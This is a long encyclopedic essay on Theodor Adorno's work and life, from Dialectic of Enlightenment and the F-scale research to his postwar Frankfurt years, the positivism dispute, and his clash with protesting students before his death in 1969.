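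To gain that power, people have to find what is repeatable in nature, and so they treat things as interchangeable. This began with sacrifice. Someone who offered the gods a hind in place of a daughter let one creature stand for another, but the rite made that particular animal sacred, whereas in a laboratory any rabbit of the right kind will do. Prices make goods interchangeable in a similar way, and Horkheimer and Adorno thought calculation had become the model for all thinking in a society organised around exchange.

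Landowners, and later factory owners, then came to treat people the same way. They mastered nature through the labour of others, whom they regarded as replaceable. The owners also had to discipline themselves, since a person who follows every impulse seldom keeps his property for long. Horkheimer and Adorno thought this self-denial defeated its own purpose. A man suppresses his wishes for pleasure and rest to preserve himself, but those wishes are a large part of the self he wants to preserve.

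Horkheimer and Adorno argued that people who have lost touch with their own needs as living creatures no longer know what their productivity is for, and pursue the means as if they were the end. Such people can still use reason to find the most efficient route to any goal, but not to judge the goal itself. Horkheimer also discussed this instrumental reason in *Eclipse of Reason* (1947). Their chapter on the Marquis de Sade illustrates it with his heroine Juliette, who plans her crimes as methodically as a scientist plans an experiment. She can use this kind of reason to see that she has been careless, but not that she has been wicked. Enlightenment thus turns back into myth, because modern people experience the economy as the heroes of myth experienced fate, as something they cannot alter. Lukács had blamed this reification on capitalism, whereas Horkheimer and Adorno traced it to the beginnings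 of civilisation.

Their best-known illustration comes from the *Odyssey*. The Sirens sing so alluringly that no sailor who hears them escapes. Odysseus plugs his rowers' ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast. When he hears the song he struggles to get free, but the men can't hear it or his orders, so they row on. Horkheimer and Adorno read this as an allegory of class society. The rowers survive because they cannot attend to anything except their work. Odysseus, the landowner, can listen because others row for him, but the ropes keep him from acting on what he hears. The song, which would otherwise have changed his life, becomes a concert that he listens to without moving, as a modern audience does.

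In Horkheimer and Adorno's reading, an ancient rule requires everyone who hears the Sirens to yield to them. Odysseus does yield, but he wins through a loophole, since the rule doesn't require the listener to be untied. They regard this cunning as an early form of calculating reason, and it works only because he does violence to himself.

The reading is memorable, but an allegory cannot prove that history went this way. The argument is weakest where it moves from things to people. A surgeon who understands hearts as interchangeable pumps uses that knowledge to save a particular patient, so general concepts do not lead to domination by themselves. Horkheimer and Adorno partly concede this. They blame "a social context which induces blindness" rather than technology, and they say that people also need concepts to measure injustice. But then the main cause is a society in which some people command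 the labour of others, much as Marx had said, and the history of thought since Homer illustrates the problem more than it explains it.

Jürgen Habermas, who had been Adorno's assistant and became Germany's leading social philosopher after him, raised the most influential objection to *Dialectic of Enlightenment*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as a charge of performative contradiction, a conflict between what a person asserts and the act of asserting it. If all reason is an instrument of domination, so is the reasoning in the book, and nobody has grounds to accept it. Habermas thought that Horkheimer and Adorno had mistaken one kind of reason for the whole. He argued that people also reason to reach an understanding, and that anyone who argues seriously presupposes that the better argument should win, regardless of who is stronger. In his view, this presupposition gives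 critics a standard for condemning domination.

Axel Honneth, a later Frankfurt philosopher, replied that the book was meant to make readers see their society differently through stories and deliberate exaggerations, not to prove a claim. He thinks it can do this without a prior foundation. His defence avoids the contradiction, but readers still need some reason to prefer this picture of society to a rival one. Amy Allen, an American critical theorist, denies that there is a contradiction. She thinks Horkheimer and Adorno wanted people to be committed to enlightenment and equally mindful of its dangers.

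Allen's reading has better support in the text. In the preface, Horkheimer and Adorno write that they have no doubt that freedom in society depends on enlightened thinking, and admit that this is an assumption. They add that their criticism should prepare "a positive concept of enlightenment". But they never worked that concept out, and sentences such as "Enlightenment is totalitarian" are easy to read as Habermas does. The charge of self-contradiction therefore fails, but Habermas is right that they say too little about what better reasoning would be like.

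### The culture industry

The most widely read chapter is about the culture industry, Horkheimer and Adorno's name for film, radio and magazines as one system that makes standardised cultural goods for profit. They write in *The Culture Industry* (1944), an older translation of the chapter, that these media are "uniform as a whole and in every part". The chapter extends the claim about standardisation from Adorno's radio studies to entertainment in general. Adorno explained in *Culture Industry Reconsidered* that their drafts used the phrase "mass culture", but they dropped it because it suggested a culture that arises spontaneously from the masses, like a modern folk art.

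Horkheimer and Adorno attribute the uniformity to economic power. The largest broadcasting company depended on the electrical industry, and the film studios depended on the banks. Companies sorted the public by income and made something for each group, such as expensive A films and cheap B films. They compare these products to the cars of Chrysler and General Motors, which differed mainly in details that enthusiasts debated. Executives defended standard products as the only way to satisfy millions of people. Horkheimer and Adorno answer that people want these products because the industry has already accustomed them to such things, so demand does not independently justify the supply.

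Film interested them most. A sound film moves so quickly that viewers who stop to think will miss something. This trains them in the alertness they need at work, so their leisure comes to resemble their job. A film also has a political effect whatever its message, because reproducing ordinary streets and offices in perfect detail makes the existing world look like the only possible one. Critics could hold society to the freedom or justice that older ideologies had promised, but a copy of reality gives them no such promise to use.

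Horkheimer and Adorno believed that consumers saw through the industry's products and went along with them anyway. They found traces of resistance in the pointless skill of circus performers and the absurd humour of Mark Twain. They dealt less well with exceptions inside the industry. They said that Orson Welles's calculated offences against Hollywood's conventions only confirmed the system, but if conventional and unconventional films both support the theory, no film could count against it. Their claim about economic concentration is easier to check, and it was largely true of Hollywood at the time. The five biggest studios owned many of the best cinemas until a 1948 Supreme Court decision led them to sell those cinemas.

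### Film music and new music

Adorno wrote *Composing for the Films* (1947) with Eisler. The book appeared under Eisler's name alone and argued that film music should do more than duplicate what the pictures show.

*Philosophy of New Music* (1949) applies the argument of *Dialectic of Enlightenment* to composers. Adorno had drafted the half on Schoenberg by 1941 and added the half on Stravinsky in 1948. He argued that twelve-tone rules give composers complete command over their notes but then start to determine the music in the composers' place. He still sided with Schoenberg, whose music he thought expressed suffering honestly. He thought the music of *The Rite of Spring* showed Stravinsky siding with the tribe that sacrifices a girl. Schoenberg disliked the book and found its treatment of Stravinsky disgusting.

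Thomas Mann read the Schoenberg half in manuscript and used it, along with Adorno's detailed suggestions for imaginary compositions, to create the composer at the centre of his novel *Doctor Faustus* (1947).

### The Authoritarian Personality

*Dialectic of Enlightenment* also has a chapter on anti-Semitism. In it Horkheimer and Adorno suggest that people who have given up much to fit into society resent anyone who seems to have avoided those sacrifices. Anti-Semites imagine that Jews enjoy "happiness without power, reward without work" and project their own forbidden wishes onto them. This hypothesis is partly psychological, and Adorno was able to examine it with questionnaires and interviews in a research project at Berkeley.

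The Institute had approached the American Jewish Committee for money around 1940, at first planning to analyse leading anti-Semitic texts. Kettler and Wheatland report that the committee thought this too remote from usable information. The committee later paid for a series of books on prejudice, including the best known, *The Authoritarian Personality* (1950), which Adorno wrote with three psychologists, Else Frenkel-Brunswik, Daniel Levinson and R. Nevitt Sanford. Fahrenberg and Steiner, in *Adorno und die Autoritaere Persoenlichkeit*, date the research to 1945 and 1946.

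More than two thousand people filled in questionnaires, marking how strongly they agreed or disagreed with each statement. Most were white, non-Jewish, middle-class Californians, and they included students, members of service clubs, prisoners at San Quentin and patients at a psychiatric clinic. The anti-Semitism scale covered opinions about Jews, the ethnocentrism scale opinions about minorities and foreigners in general, and a third scale political and economic conservatism. The F-scale (F for fascism) was more indirect. Rantt's *Can Americans’ Susceptibility To Fascism Be Measured?* explains that the other three recorded open opinions, whereas the F-scale was meant to detect the tendencies beneath them.

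To build the F scale, the researchers listed nine traits that they thought made a person receptive to fascist propaganda, including conventionalism, submission to authority, aggression against rule-breakers, superstition, admiration for toughness and excessive concern with other people's sex lives. They then wrote statements that expressed these traits without mentioning any minority. Futility Closet's *The F Scale* (2018) reprints the statement that no decent person could ever think of hurting a close friend or relative. The researchers suspected that people who deny all hostility towards those close to them will direct it at outsiders. They revised the scale twice, cutting it from thirty-eight statements to thirty and dropping those that did not separate high scorers from low scorers or predict prejudice.

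Bergquist gives the correlation between ethnocentrism and anti-Semitism as .80, where 1 would be a perfect match, so people who disliked Jews usually disliked other minorities too. The correlation between the F-scale and ethnocentrism rose from .65 in the first version to .73 in the last, where the two scores shared about half their variation. This is a strong result for a questionnaire, but less impressive than it looks because the researchers had kept the statements that worked.

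They also interviewed eighty people who had scored very high or very low on ethnocentrism, asking about their parents, childhood, work and politics. High scorers tended to praise their parents in stock phrases and to recall harsh discipline. Low scorers could criticise their parents and still be fond of them. In the final chapter, *Conclusions*, the researchers argue that a child who learns to see the family as a hierarchy of the strong and the weak is likely to see marriage, religion and politics in the same way. But the interviewers had studied each person's questionnaire beforehand, so they may partly have found what they expected.

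Adorno co-wrote the chapter of *The Authoritarian Personality* on the F-scale, and he alone wrote four chapters on the interviews, about 180 of the book's nearly one thousand pages. These four cover prejudice, politics, religion and the types of high and low scorers. He described "pseudoconservatives", who profess traditional American values but would willingly abolish the institutions that embody them. He thought the "manipulative" type potentially the most dangerous of the high scorers. Such a person feels little hatred but embodies instrumental reason, treating everything, including other people, as material to be organised. Adorno's example was Heinrich Himmler.

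Critics attacked the F-scale throughout the 1950s. Agreeing with any statement raised the score, so people who tend to agree with whatever they read would look like potential fascists. The prejudice scales had the same defect, which would raise their correlation with the F-scale. Jackson and Messick (1956), in *The Measurement of Authoritarian Attitudes*, suggested that this habit of agreeing might account for more of the F-scale's correlations than the content of the statements did. The sample was another weakness, and the researchers themselves wrote that only a representative study could establish how common prejudice was or whether their findings held generally.

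In 1954 the sociologist Edward Shils objected that the scale missed authoritarians on the left, since a devoted Communist could submit to his party and hate its enemies while rejecting every statement on the list. Adorno had noticed something similar in the interviews. He described a "rigid" type of low scorer, who had adopted tolerance as a ready-made creed and thought in stereotypes, as prejudiced people did. The scale could not distinguish this type from other low scorers.

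Other critics accused the study of reducing fascism to psychology, which was not Adorno's view. In a text he left out of the book, he wrote that the sources of prejudice lay in social factors "incomparably stronger than the 'psyche' of any one individual involved". *Authoritarianism* takes this passage from a 2017 essay by Peter Gordon. According to the published conclusion, too, fascist potential is a product of the total organisation of society, and psychologists alone cannot remove it. Even so, the book does not investigate the social causes. If society as a whole produces authoritarian characters, the large differences in scores between people in the same society also need explaining. The study attributes these differences to the family, but it did not examine the social and economic processes that shape families.

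Psychologists now treat the F-scale mainly as a forerunner of better measures. The most widely used successor is the right-wing authoritarianism scale that Bob Altemeyer published in 1981. He kept only conventionalism, submission and aggression, and he balanced the wording so that agreement does not always raise the score. Scores on his scale still correlate with prejudice, so a tendency to agree with statements regardless of content cannot fully explain the Berkeley finding. In 2022 Thomas Costello and colleagues published a scale for left-wing authoritarianism and found that high scorers shared many traits with right-wing authoritarians, which supports Shils's criticism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still calls *The Authoritarian Personality* a touchstone for social psychology, and political theorists have returned to it to understand the rise of authoritarian populism.

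### Minima Moralia

Adorno began *Minima Moralia* in 1944 for Horkheimer's fiftieth birthday and published it in 1951, with the subtitle *Reflections from Damaged Life*. The title reverses that of the *Magna Moralia*, or "Great Ethics", a treatise attributed to Aristotle. Adorno thought nobody could write a great ethics any more, so he wrote 153 short pieces that examined the state of society through subjects such as gifts, marriage and slippers.

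In "Refuge for the Homeless", the eighteenth section of *Minima Moralia*, Adorno asks how a decent person should live in a house. He rejects each option. The old family home is comfortable only to those who ignore how it was paid for. Modern functional houses are cases that experts have designed for people they do not know. Someone who buys a period house embalms himself alive, and someone who moves into a hotel treats what emigrants are forced to do as a virtue. The worst off have no choice and live in slums, trailers or camps. Adorno was writing while bombs were destroying European cities, and he claims that technology had already sealed the fate of houses and the bombing only carried it out.

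He then advises leading a private life where there is no alternative, but not attaching much importance to it. Nietzsche had counted not owning a house as part of his good luck. Adorno adds that today "it is part of morality not to be at home in one's home". He sees a difficulty in this. In his view, nobody has a right to cling to possessions when industry could provide plenty for everyone, but a person without possessions becomes dependent on others and so helps to keep the system going. People who act on the first thought grow careless with things and eventually with people, while the second gives property owners an excuse to keep what they have. The piece ends with Adorno's most quoted sentence, "Wrong life cannot be lived rightly."

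In context, that sentence denies only that a private arrangement, however tasteful or scrupulous, can put a person in the right while other people live in camps. Adorno has just recommended one attitude over several others, so he must think that some ways of living are less wrong. Read alone, the sentence might seem to excuse anything, since there is little reason to try to live rightly if nobody can. The argument is strong against people who regard a well-chosen home as a moral achievement. It is weaker as a claim about life as a whole, because Adorno generalizes from housing to everything in a single sentence. For example, a person who shelters a refugee in his home does some good with it, even if he still has no right to own it.

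## Return to Frankfurt, 1949–1969

Adorno left the United States at the end of October 1949. The city of Frankfurt had appointed Horkheimer to a chair at the university as restitution, and Adorno at first came only to stand in for him. That month a group of American social scientists published an appeal to re-establish the Institute in Frankfurt. Olick (2007) lists Lazarsfeld among them in *Collective Memory and Nonpublic Opinion*, so Lazarsfeld evidently bore no grudge from the radio project. The Institute reopened in 1951.

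Knatz (2024), in *The Perils of Privacy and Passivity*, writes that Horkheimer, Pollock and Adorno all returned reluctantly, mainly to teach, while Wiggershaus thinks nobody was keener to go back than Adorno. In a 1965 talk, Adorno gave two reasons for returning. He wanted to live where he had spent his childhood, and he wanted to write in German, because American editors had smoothed his texts until he hardly recognised them.

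Adorno had to interrupt his new career almost at once, because he would have lost his American citizenship by staying abroad. He spent 1952–53 in Beverly Hills as research director of the Hacker Psychiatric Foundation, where he analysed a newspaper's horoscope column. He then settled in Frankfurt for good and in 1958 succeeded Horkheimer as director of the Institute.

After returning to Frankfurt, Adorno judged America more kindly than he had in Los Angeles. In *Kultur and Culture*, a lecture of the late 1950s that appeared in English in 2009, he argued that Germans were wrong to call Americans uncultured. Americans use "culture" to mean the way people master nature and deal with one another, while Germans use it for works of the mind, which he thought had made them forget that culture should also shape political life. He found democracy more substantial in America. He argued that people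 defer less to authority and treat one another with more goodwill where everybody meets as buyers and sellers. The same conditions put pressure on people to conform, which he considered especially dangerous for émigré intellectuals. This was still a large concession, because he usually blamed commercial exchange for making people interchangeable, and here he credited it with part of their freedom.

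### The Group Experiment

The American authorities had been polling Germans since 1945, with some reassuring results. Adorno and his colleagues distrusted these results because respondents knew which answers the occupiers wanted to hear, and because many people have no settled opinion on a public question until they have to argue about it. Horkheimer wanted to recreate the conversation of strangers in a railway compartment, who say things they would not say in public. Franz Böhm, a Christian Democrat who wrote the preface to the study, compared public opinion to Sunday clothes and said that another opinion circulated behind it "like a second currency".

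Between the winter of 1950 and the end of 1951, the Institute brought together 137 groups with more than 1,600 participants. Each group had between eight and twenty-six members who shared an occupation, a pastime or a political affiliation. The researchers played each group a recorded letter home from Sergeant Colburn, an occupation soldier they had invented. Colburn calls the Germans hardworking and good-natured, but he worries that they have not taken to heart what was done under Hitler and would follow the next strong man. He also objects when Germans compare the murder of the Jews to lynching in America, since the German state organised the murders and the American state prosecutes lynching. The groups then talked for about ninety minutes. In the second half, the moderator put standard arguments to them to get them to state their views more exactly.

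Knatz analyses a discussion among eight fashion-design apprentices in Frankfurt in December 1950. One concedes that Colburn understands the Germans quite well, but says that her generation learned of the crimes only after 1945 and that the Nazis had organised young people completely from childhood. Another, who had marched in a silent rally at ten, says that supporting a political rally now would have felt like a sin. The group presents itself as passive under Hitler and takes this as a reason to stay out of democratic politics too.

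Adorno examined twenty-five of the discussions in "Guilt and Defense", his part of the report that Pollock edited in 1955. Many speakers complained that foreigners generalised about Germans. Adorno noticed that, since the Nazis had generalised about Jews, a speaker who condemned all generalisation could distance himself from the Nazis and appear as the victim of a similar injustice. Adorno thought people would not work so hard at such defences unless they half knew there was something to defend. He attributed the effort to "collective narcissism", by which he meant that people had drawn their self-esteem from the nation's power and could not bear to see the nation discredited.

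The apprentices' discussion partly supports Adorno. They set about refuting the charge that all Germans are guilty, even though Colburn's letter rejects that charge. But innocent people also defend themselves when they think they are being accused, so the apprentices' defence alone does not reveal a hidden sense of guilt.

The psychologist Peter Hofstätter attacked the study in 1957. More than 60 per cent of the participants had said nothing in the discussions. Hofstätter argued that when they were counted, the data showed an undemocratic attitude in no more than 15 per cent, about the same share as in other countries. He also objected to the letter, because the researchers seemed to believe that people tell the truth when they are angry, whereas he thought that someone who has been provoked will say almost anything. He called the analysis an accusation and added that no individual could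 take upon himself the horror of Auschwitz.

Adorno replied that there was no more reason to count the silent participants as democrats than as anti-democrats. He wrote that Hofstätter was declaring the method useless in order to deny its findings, and that it was the victims who had had to bear the horror of Auschwitz. He also altered an old proverb about not mentioning the noose in a hanged man's house, saying that one should not mention it in the hangman's house either, or people might suspect one of resentment.

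Adorno was right about the silent participants, but his answer also means that the study could not show how common these attitudes were. Hofstätter's point about anger is weaker, because a provocation may make people exaggerate but does not explain why so many of them gave the same few excuses. Olick raises a different doubt. He studied what German politicians were saying openly in those years and found much of what Adorno had found in the discussion groups. If so, the opinions described as a "second currency" were being expressed in public all along.

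### Speaking about the Nazi past

Olick and Andrew Perrin, the editors of *Guilt and defense*, argue that Adorno's best-known lecture on the Nazi past, "The Meaning of Working Through the Past" (1959), makes sense only as the conclusion of this research and the quarrel over it. Germans often spoke of "working through" the past when they wanted to close the subject, but Adorno wanted them to work through it in the literal sense. He told of a woman who was shaken by a stage version of Anne Frank's diary and said that that girl, at least, should have been allowed to live. He counted this as a first step towards understanding, but thought Anne Frank's case had also given the woman an excuse to forget all the other victims.

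Adorno said in the lecture that he feared the survival of National Socialism within democracy more than the survival of fascist groups opposed to it. West Germans had accepted democracy because it brought prosperity, and did not yet regard it as their own affair. Most of them also depended on economic conditions they could not influence. They had to adapt, and he thought they would find this easiest if they gave up judging for themselves, as they had under Hitler.

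Adorno tried to reach people directly, on the radio and in lecture halls. Michael Schwarz reports in the *Journal of Adorno Studies* (2025) that between 1954 and 1962 Adorno spoke eight times at training weeks for civil servants in Hesse. He improvised from a page of keywords and wanted his listeners to argue with him. The talks are much easier to follow than his books, but he generally refused to print them because he thought improvised speech too imprecise. In a 1967 lecture, he analysed the National Democratic Party, a new far-right party that had just entered several state parliaments, and gave practical advice on how to oppose it without moralising. The lecture became a bestseller when it came out in 2019.

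Adorno begins the radio talk "Education after Auschwitz" (1966) with the demand that Auschwitz not happen again, which he places before every other aim of education. A good education in the usual sense had not prevented it. Schwarz recalls an example from the Swiss writer Max Frisch, whom Adorno sometimes cited. Reinhard Heydrich, a chief planner of the murder of the Jews, was an excellent musician. Adorno therefore wanted teachers to work on character. He criticised the ideal of toughness, because people who learn to ignore their own pain feel entitled to ignore the pain of others. He also worried about people who love technology for its own sake, such as an engineer who designs an efficient railway to Auschwitz and forgets what happens to the passengers. To counter these attitudes, he advocated autonomy, the ability to reflect and to refuse to go along.

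West German democracy proved sturdier than Adorno feared. In the federal election held a few weeks after his death, the National Democrats won 4.3 per cent and no seats. He probably underestimated how attached people can become to a system they first accept for its benefits. The result does not show that he was wrong to warn people, since warnings like his may have helped.

Adorno made his most famous remark about Auschwitz in "Cultural Criticism and Society", an essay he wrote in 1949: "To write poetry after Auschwitz is barbaric." The remark was part of an argument about culture as a whole, though many readers took it as a ban on poetry. Adorno argued that German culture had failed to prevent the murders, so anyone who carried on with it as if nothing had happened was helping people to forget them. The critic who pointed this out belonged to the same culture and, he thought, was no better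 placed than the poet.

The poet Hans Magnus Enzensberger answered that literature had to resist this verdict. Adorno partly agreed in "Commitment" (1962), where he refused to soften his statement but added that suffering also requires the art it seems to rule out, because it can hardly be expressed any other way. He went further in *Negative Dialectics* (1966), writing that people whose suffering never ends are as entitled to express it as a torture victim is to cry out, and so he may have been wrong about poems. He then asked whether someone who had escaped by chance could go on living after Auschwitz at all. He had withdrawn the ban, but he still objected to art that makes mass murder bearable or even beautiful.

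### The positivism dispute

In October 1961 the German Sociological Society invited Karl Popper to Tübingen to speak on the logic of the social sciences, with Adorno replying. Popper, an Austrian-born philosopher who taught in London, put forward twenty-seven theses. Science begins with problems, he said, not with observations. A scientist proposes a solution and others try to refute it. Deductive logic makes refutation possible, because if a theory implies something false, at least one of its assumptions must be false. Successful tests can never prove a theory, but one that survives serious criticism deserves provisional acceptance. Popper thought objectivity came from scientists' rivalry and from institutions that let them criticise one another, and he did not expect individual scientists to be impartial.

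Adorno agreed with much of Popper's argument. Both men rejected the ideas that sociologists should start by collecting facts, that they could rid themselves of all values, and that a speaker's social position settles whether a statement is true. Popper told a story about an anthropologist who spent a four-day conference recording who dominated whom while ignoring the arguments. Adorno had made almost the same complaint about the radio researchers who measured listeners' reactions without analysing the music. The sociologist Ralf Dahrendorf, who reported on the discussion, remarked that the two could almost have seemed to agree.

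Popper and Adorno disagreed about society as a whole. Popper thought that nobody can study a whole society in all its aspects. He wanted sociologists to explain particular events by reconstructing the situation in which people acted, including the institutions around them, until the action appears reasonable. Adorno held that everything people do and think depends on the structure of society, which he saw as organised around exchange. He thought that society as a whole exists only through what individuals do. But he said that no experiment could prove that everything depends on it, because an experiment isolates a few factors and the whole is never one factor among others.

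In an earlier essay, Adorno gives the example of a survey which finds that workers no longer think of themselves as workers. The finding may be accurate, but it does not show that classes have disappeared, because whether someone has to sell his labour does not depend on how he describes himself. A researcher who relies only on the survey will mistake an opinion about society for a fact about its structure. The example is a good argument for having a theory of class, but it does not support the much larger claim that every social fact depends on society as a whole. Popper could fairly ask what would count against that claim, since if no experiment can confirm it, presumably none can refute it either.

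Adorno and Popper also disagreed about contradictions. For Popper, a contradiction in a theory shows that the theory contains a mistake. Adorno replied that the contradiction may lie in society, and that a sociologist who removes it from his theory will misdescribe what he is studying. For example, a society can promise everyone freedom while making most people dependent. But a statement describing this conflict is not itself contradictory, so a follower of Popper can accept it without giving up any logic. Adorno's objection works against sociologists who ignore such conflicts, but it does not refute Popper's rule.

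A political difference underlay this dispute. Adorno thought that only someone who can imagine a different society can see the existing one as a problem. Popper distrusted plans for a different society and preferred to remedy evils one at a time. From 1963, Habermas and the philosopher Hans Albert continued the argument more sharply. When the papers came out as a book in 1969, the word "positivism" became attached to the dispute, although Popper rejected the label and had spent much of his career criticising the positivists.

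### *Negative Dialectics*

Adorno worked out the philosophical basis of his position in *Negative Dialectics*. To think about anything, he says, we have to bring it under a concept and so identify it as something. But he objects to identity thinking, which treats a thing as fully captured by its concept. His term for whatever the concept leaves out is "the non-identical".

Adorno's own example is the judgement that a man is free. The concept fits a worker who has signed an employment contract, because nobody owns him and he can give notice, which a serf could not do. But he also falls short of it, because he must take some job to live, and the idea of freedom includes more than a choice between employers. There is also more to him than the concept covers, since he has a body, a history and wishes that do not appear in the contract.

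Adorno keeps the concept of freedom and uses it to state exactly where the worker's life falls short. He rejects redefining freedom as the absence of legal compulsion, which would make the worker free by definition, because we would lose the standard by which we can see that something is missing. He also rejects calling the worker's freedom a fraud and dropping the word, because that would make the worker's position look no better than a serf's. He calls his approach determinate negation, a criticism that identifies a specific failure, from which we can learn something specific. He treats exchange in the same way. The exchange of work for wages is supposed to be equal, and he wants society to make it so, because abolishing exchange outright might bring back the direct rule of the strong.

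Adorno learned this way of using contradictions from Hegel. But Hegel believed that thought could finally reconcile concept and thing in a higher unity that preserves both, and that the modern world was essentially rational. Adorno thought that a philosopher who announces such a unity while people still suffer is covering up their suffering. "The need to let suffering speak is a condition of all truth," he writes. The contradiction in the worker's freedom will disappear only when the worker's situation changes, not through further thought. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he even held that people in a right society would no longer need dialectics.

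Although Adorno writes a long book about the non-identical, or what escapes concepts, he says he has no direct access to it and can show it only where a particular concept fails. He also uses a method taken from Benjamin, grouping several concepts around one subject so that each shows something the others leave out.

A more serious problem is that most concepts are not meant to capture everything about a thing. A doctor who calls a man a patient does not deny that the man is also a father. What words like "patient" or "rabbit" leave out does no harm. Adorno's argument works best for concepts such as freedom and justice, which set a standard that things can fail to meet. He could reply that institutions often do act as if a label were the whole person, and that the Nazis carried this to its extreme when they murdered people as specimens of a group. This is true and important, but the fault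 then lies more with the institutions than with concepts, as in *Dialectic of Enlightenment*.

Adorno made a related argument about art in *Aesthetic Theory*, which he left unfinished and which was published in 1970. He held that a modern work of art is autonomous because the artist follows the demands of the work rather than those of a patron or party. Society still shapes the work, since the artist's materials and techniques have a history, and the conflicts of the time reappear as problems of form. He admired Samuel Beckett's plays, which contain no political message, so much that he meant to dedicate the book to Beckett. In *Endgame*, conversation breaks down and the characters have nothing left to do, and Adorno thought this conveyed more about the postwar world than a play with a thesis could. He called art "the social antithesis of society" because a work that serves no purpose contradicts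 a world in which everything has to be useful. The theory explains why he distrusted political art, but it gives critics little basis for agreeing on which social conflict a work's form expresses.

### The conflict with the students

Many of the students who protested in West Germany in the late 1960s had learned from Adorno to criticise their society. He shared their opposition to the Vietnam War and to the emergency laws, which gave the government special powers in a crisis. After a policeman shot and killed the student Benno Ohnesorg in June 1967, Adorno spoke about it in his lectures. But he would not endorse the students' programme of direct action, and they began to ask what critical theory was for.

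Hans-Jürgen Krahl, a leader of the Socialist German Students' League and a doctoral student of Adorno's, argued that Adorno's theory was contradictory because Adorno called for an end to domination but identified nobody who might bring it about and offered no form of organisation to those who wanted to try. Krahl thought that Adorno's experience of fascism had also made him afraid of resistance, because he expected any militant action on the left to provoke terror from the right. Krahl liked to tell how Adorno, the only professor to visit a sit-in, walked towards the microphone amid applause and then slipped past it into the philosophy seminar.

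In January 1969 Krahl and a large group of students entered the Institute, saying they were looking for a room for a discussion. Adorno and his fellow directors believed they meant to occupy the building and called the police, who arrested seventy-six people. The Institute brought charges against Krahl.

Herbert Marcuse, a former member of the Institute who had stayed in America and become a hero of the student movement, sided with the students. In the letters published as Adorno and Marcuse (2014), *Correspondence on the German Student Movement*, he told Adorno that he would not have called the police over an occupied room unless someone had threatened violence. He agreed that the situation was not revolutionary, but he found it so suffocating that people had to rebel to breathe. He reminded Adorno that the students had learned from both of them, and he thought theorists who refused to support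 the protest their own work had encouraged would be helping the existing order.

Adorno answered that the two of them had lived through the murder of the Jews without being able to act, and that action was blocked again now. He gave fuller reasons in "Marginalia to Theory and Praxis" (1969). Barricades, he argued, were ridiculous against people who administered the atomic bomb. When real change is out of reach, people turn to "pseudo-activity", which makes them feel effective but changes nothing. They also become impatient with any thought that does not tell them what to do next. Adorno saw this impatience as instrumental reason again, because such people valued thinking only as a means. He considered thinking itself a form of action, because a person who understands his situation is harder to manipulate.

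Adorno was right that the students could not overthrow the state, but Marcuse had already granted this. They disagreed about whether protest without any hope of revolution was worth supporting. Adorno's argument against pseudo-activity does not settle that question, because a protest can fail as a revolution and still stop a law or change what people think. He had publicly opposed the emergency laws himself, and in "Education after Auschwitz" he had praised people who refuse to go along. The students could reasonably say that they were refusing to go along. His better argument was against the demand that every theory prove itself in immediate action, which would have prevented him from writing most of his books.

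When Adorno began his lecture course in April 1969, students demanded that he publicly criticise himself for calling the police. One wrote on the blackboard that capitalism would never cease if Adorno was left in peace. Three women surrounded him, bared their breasts and scattered petals over him, and he left the hall. Soon afterwards, when an interviewer from *Der Spiegel* said that the world had still seemed in order two weeks earlier, Adorno replied, "Not to me." He tried to resume the lectures in June but cancelled them after more disruption.

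Conservative colleagues meanwhile held Adorno personally responsible for the unrest. In *What's So Scary About the Frankfurt School?*, Shorris (2026) explains that the "cultural Marxism" conspiracy theory blames the Frankfurt School for the decline of the West. Adorno's record fits badly with that account, since he spent his last months resisting students who wanted to turn his theory into a political programme.

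On 18 July 1969 Adorno testified at Krahl's trial. He then went on holiday with his wife to Zermatt in the Swiss Alps, where he went up a mountain against medical advice. He died of a heart attack in the nearby town of Visp on 6 August, aged sixty-five.
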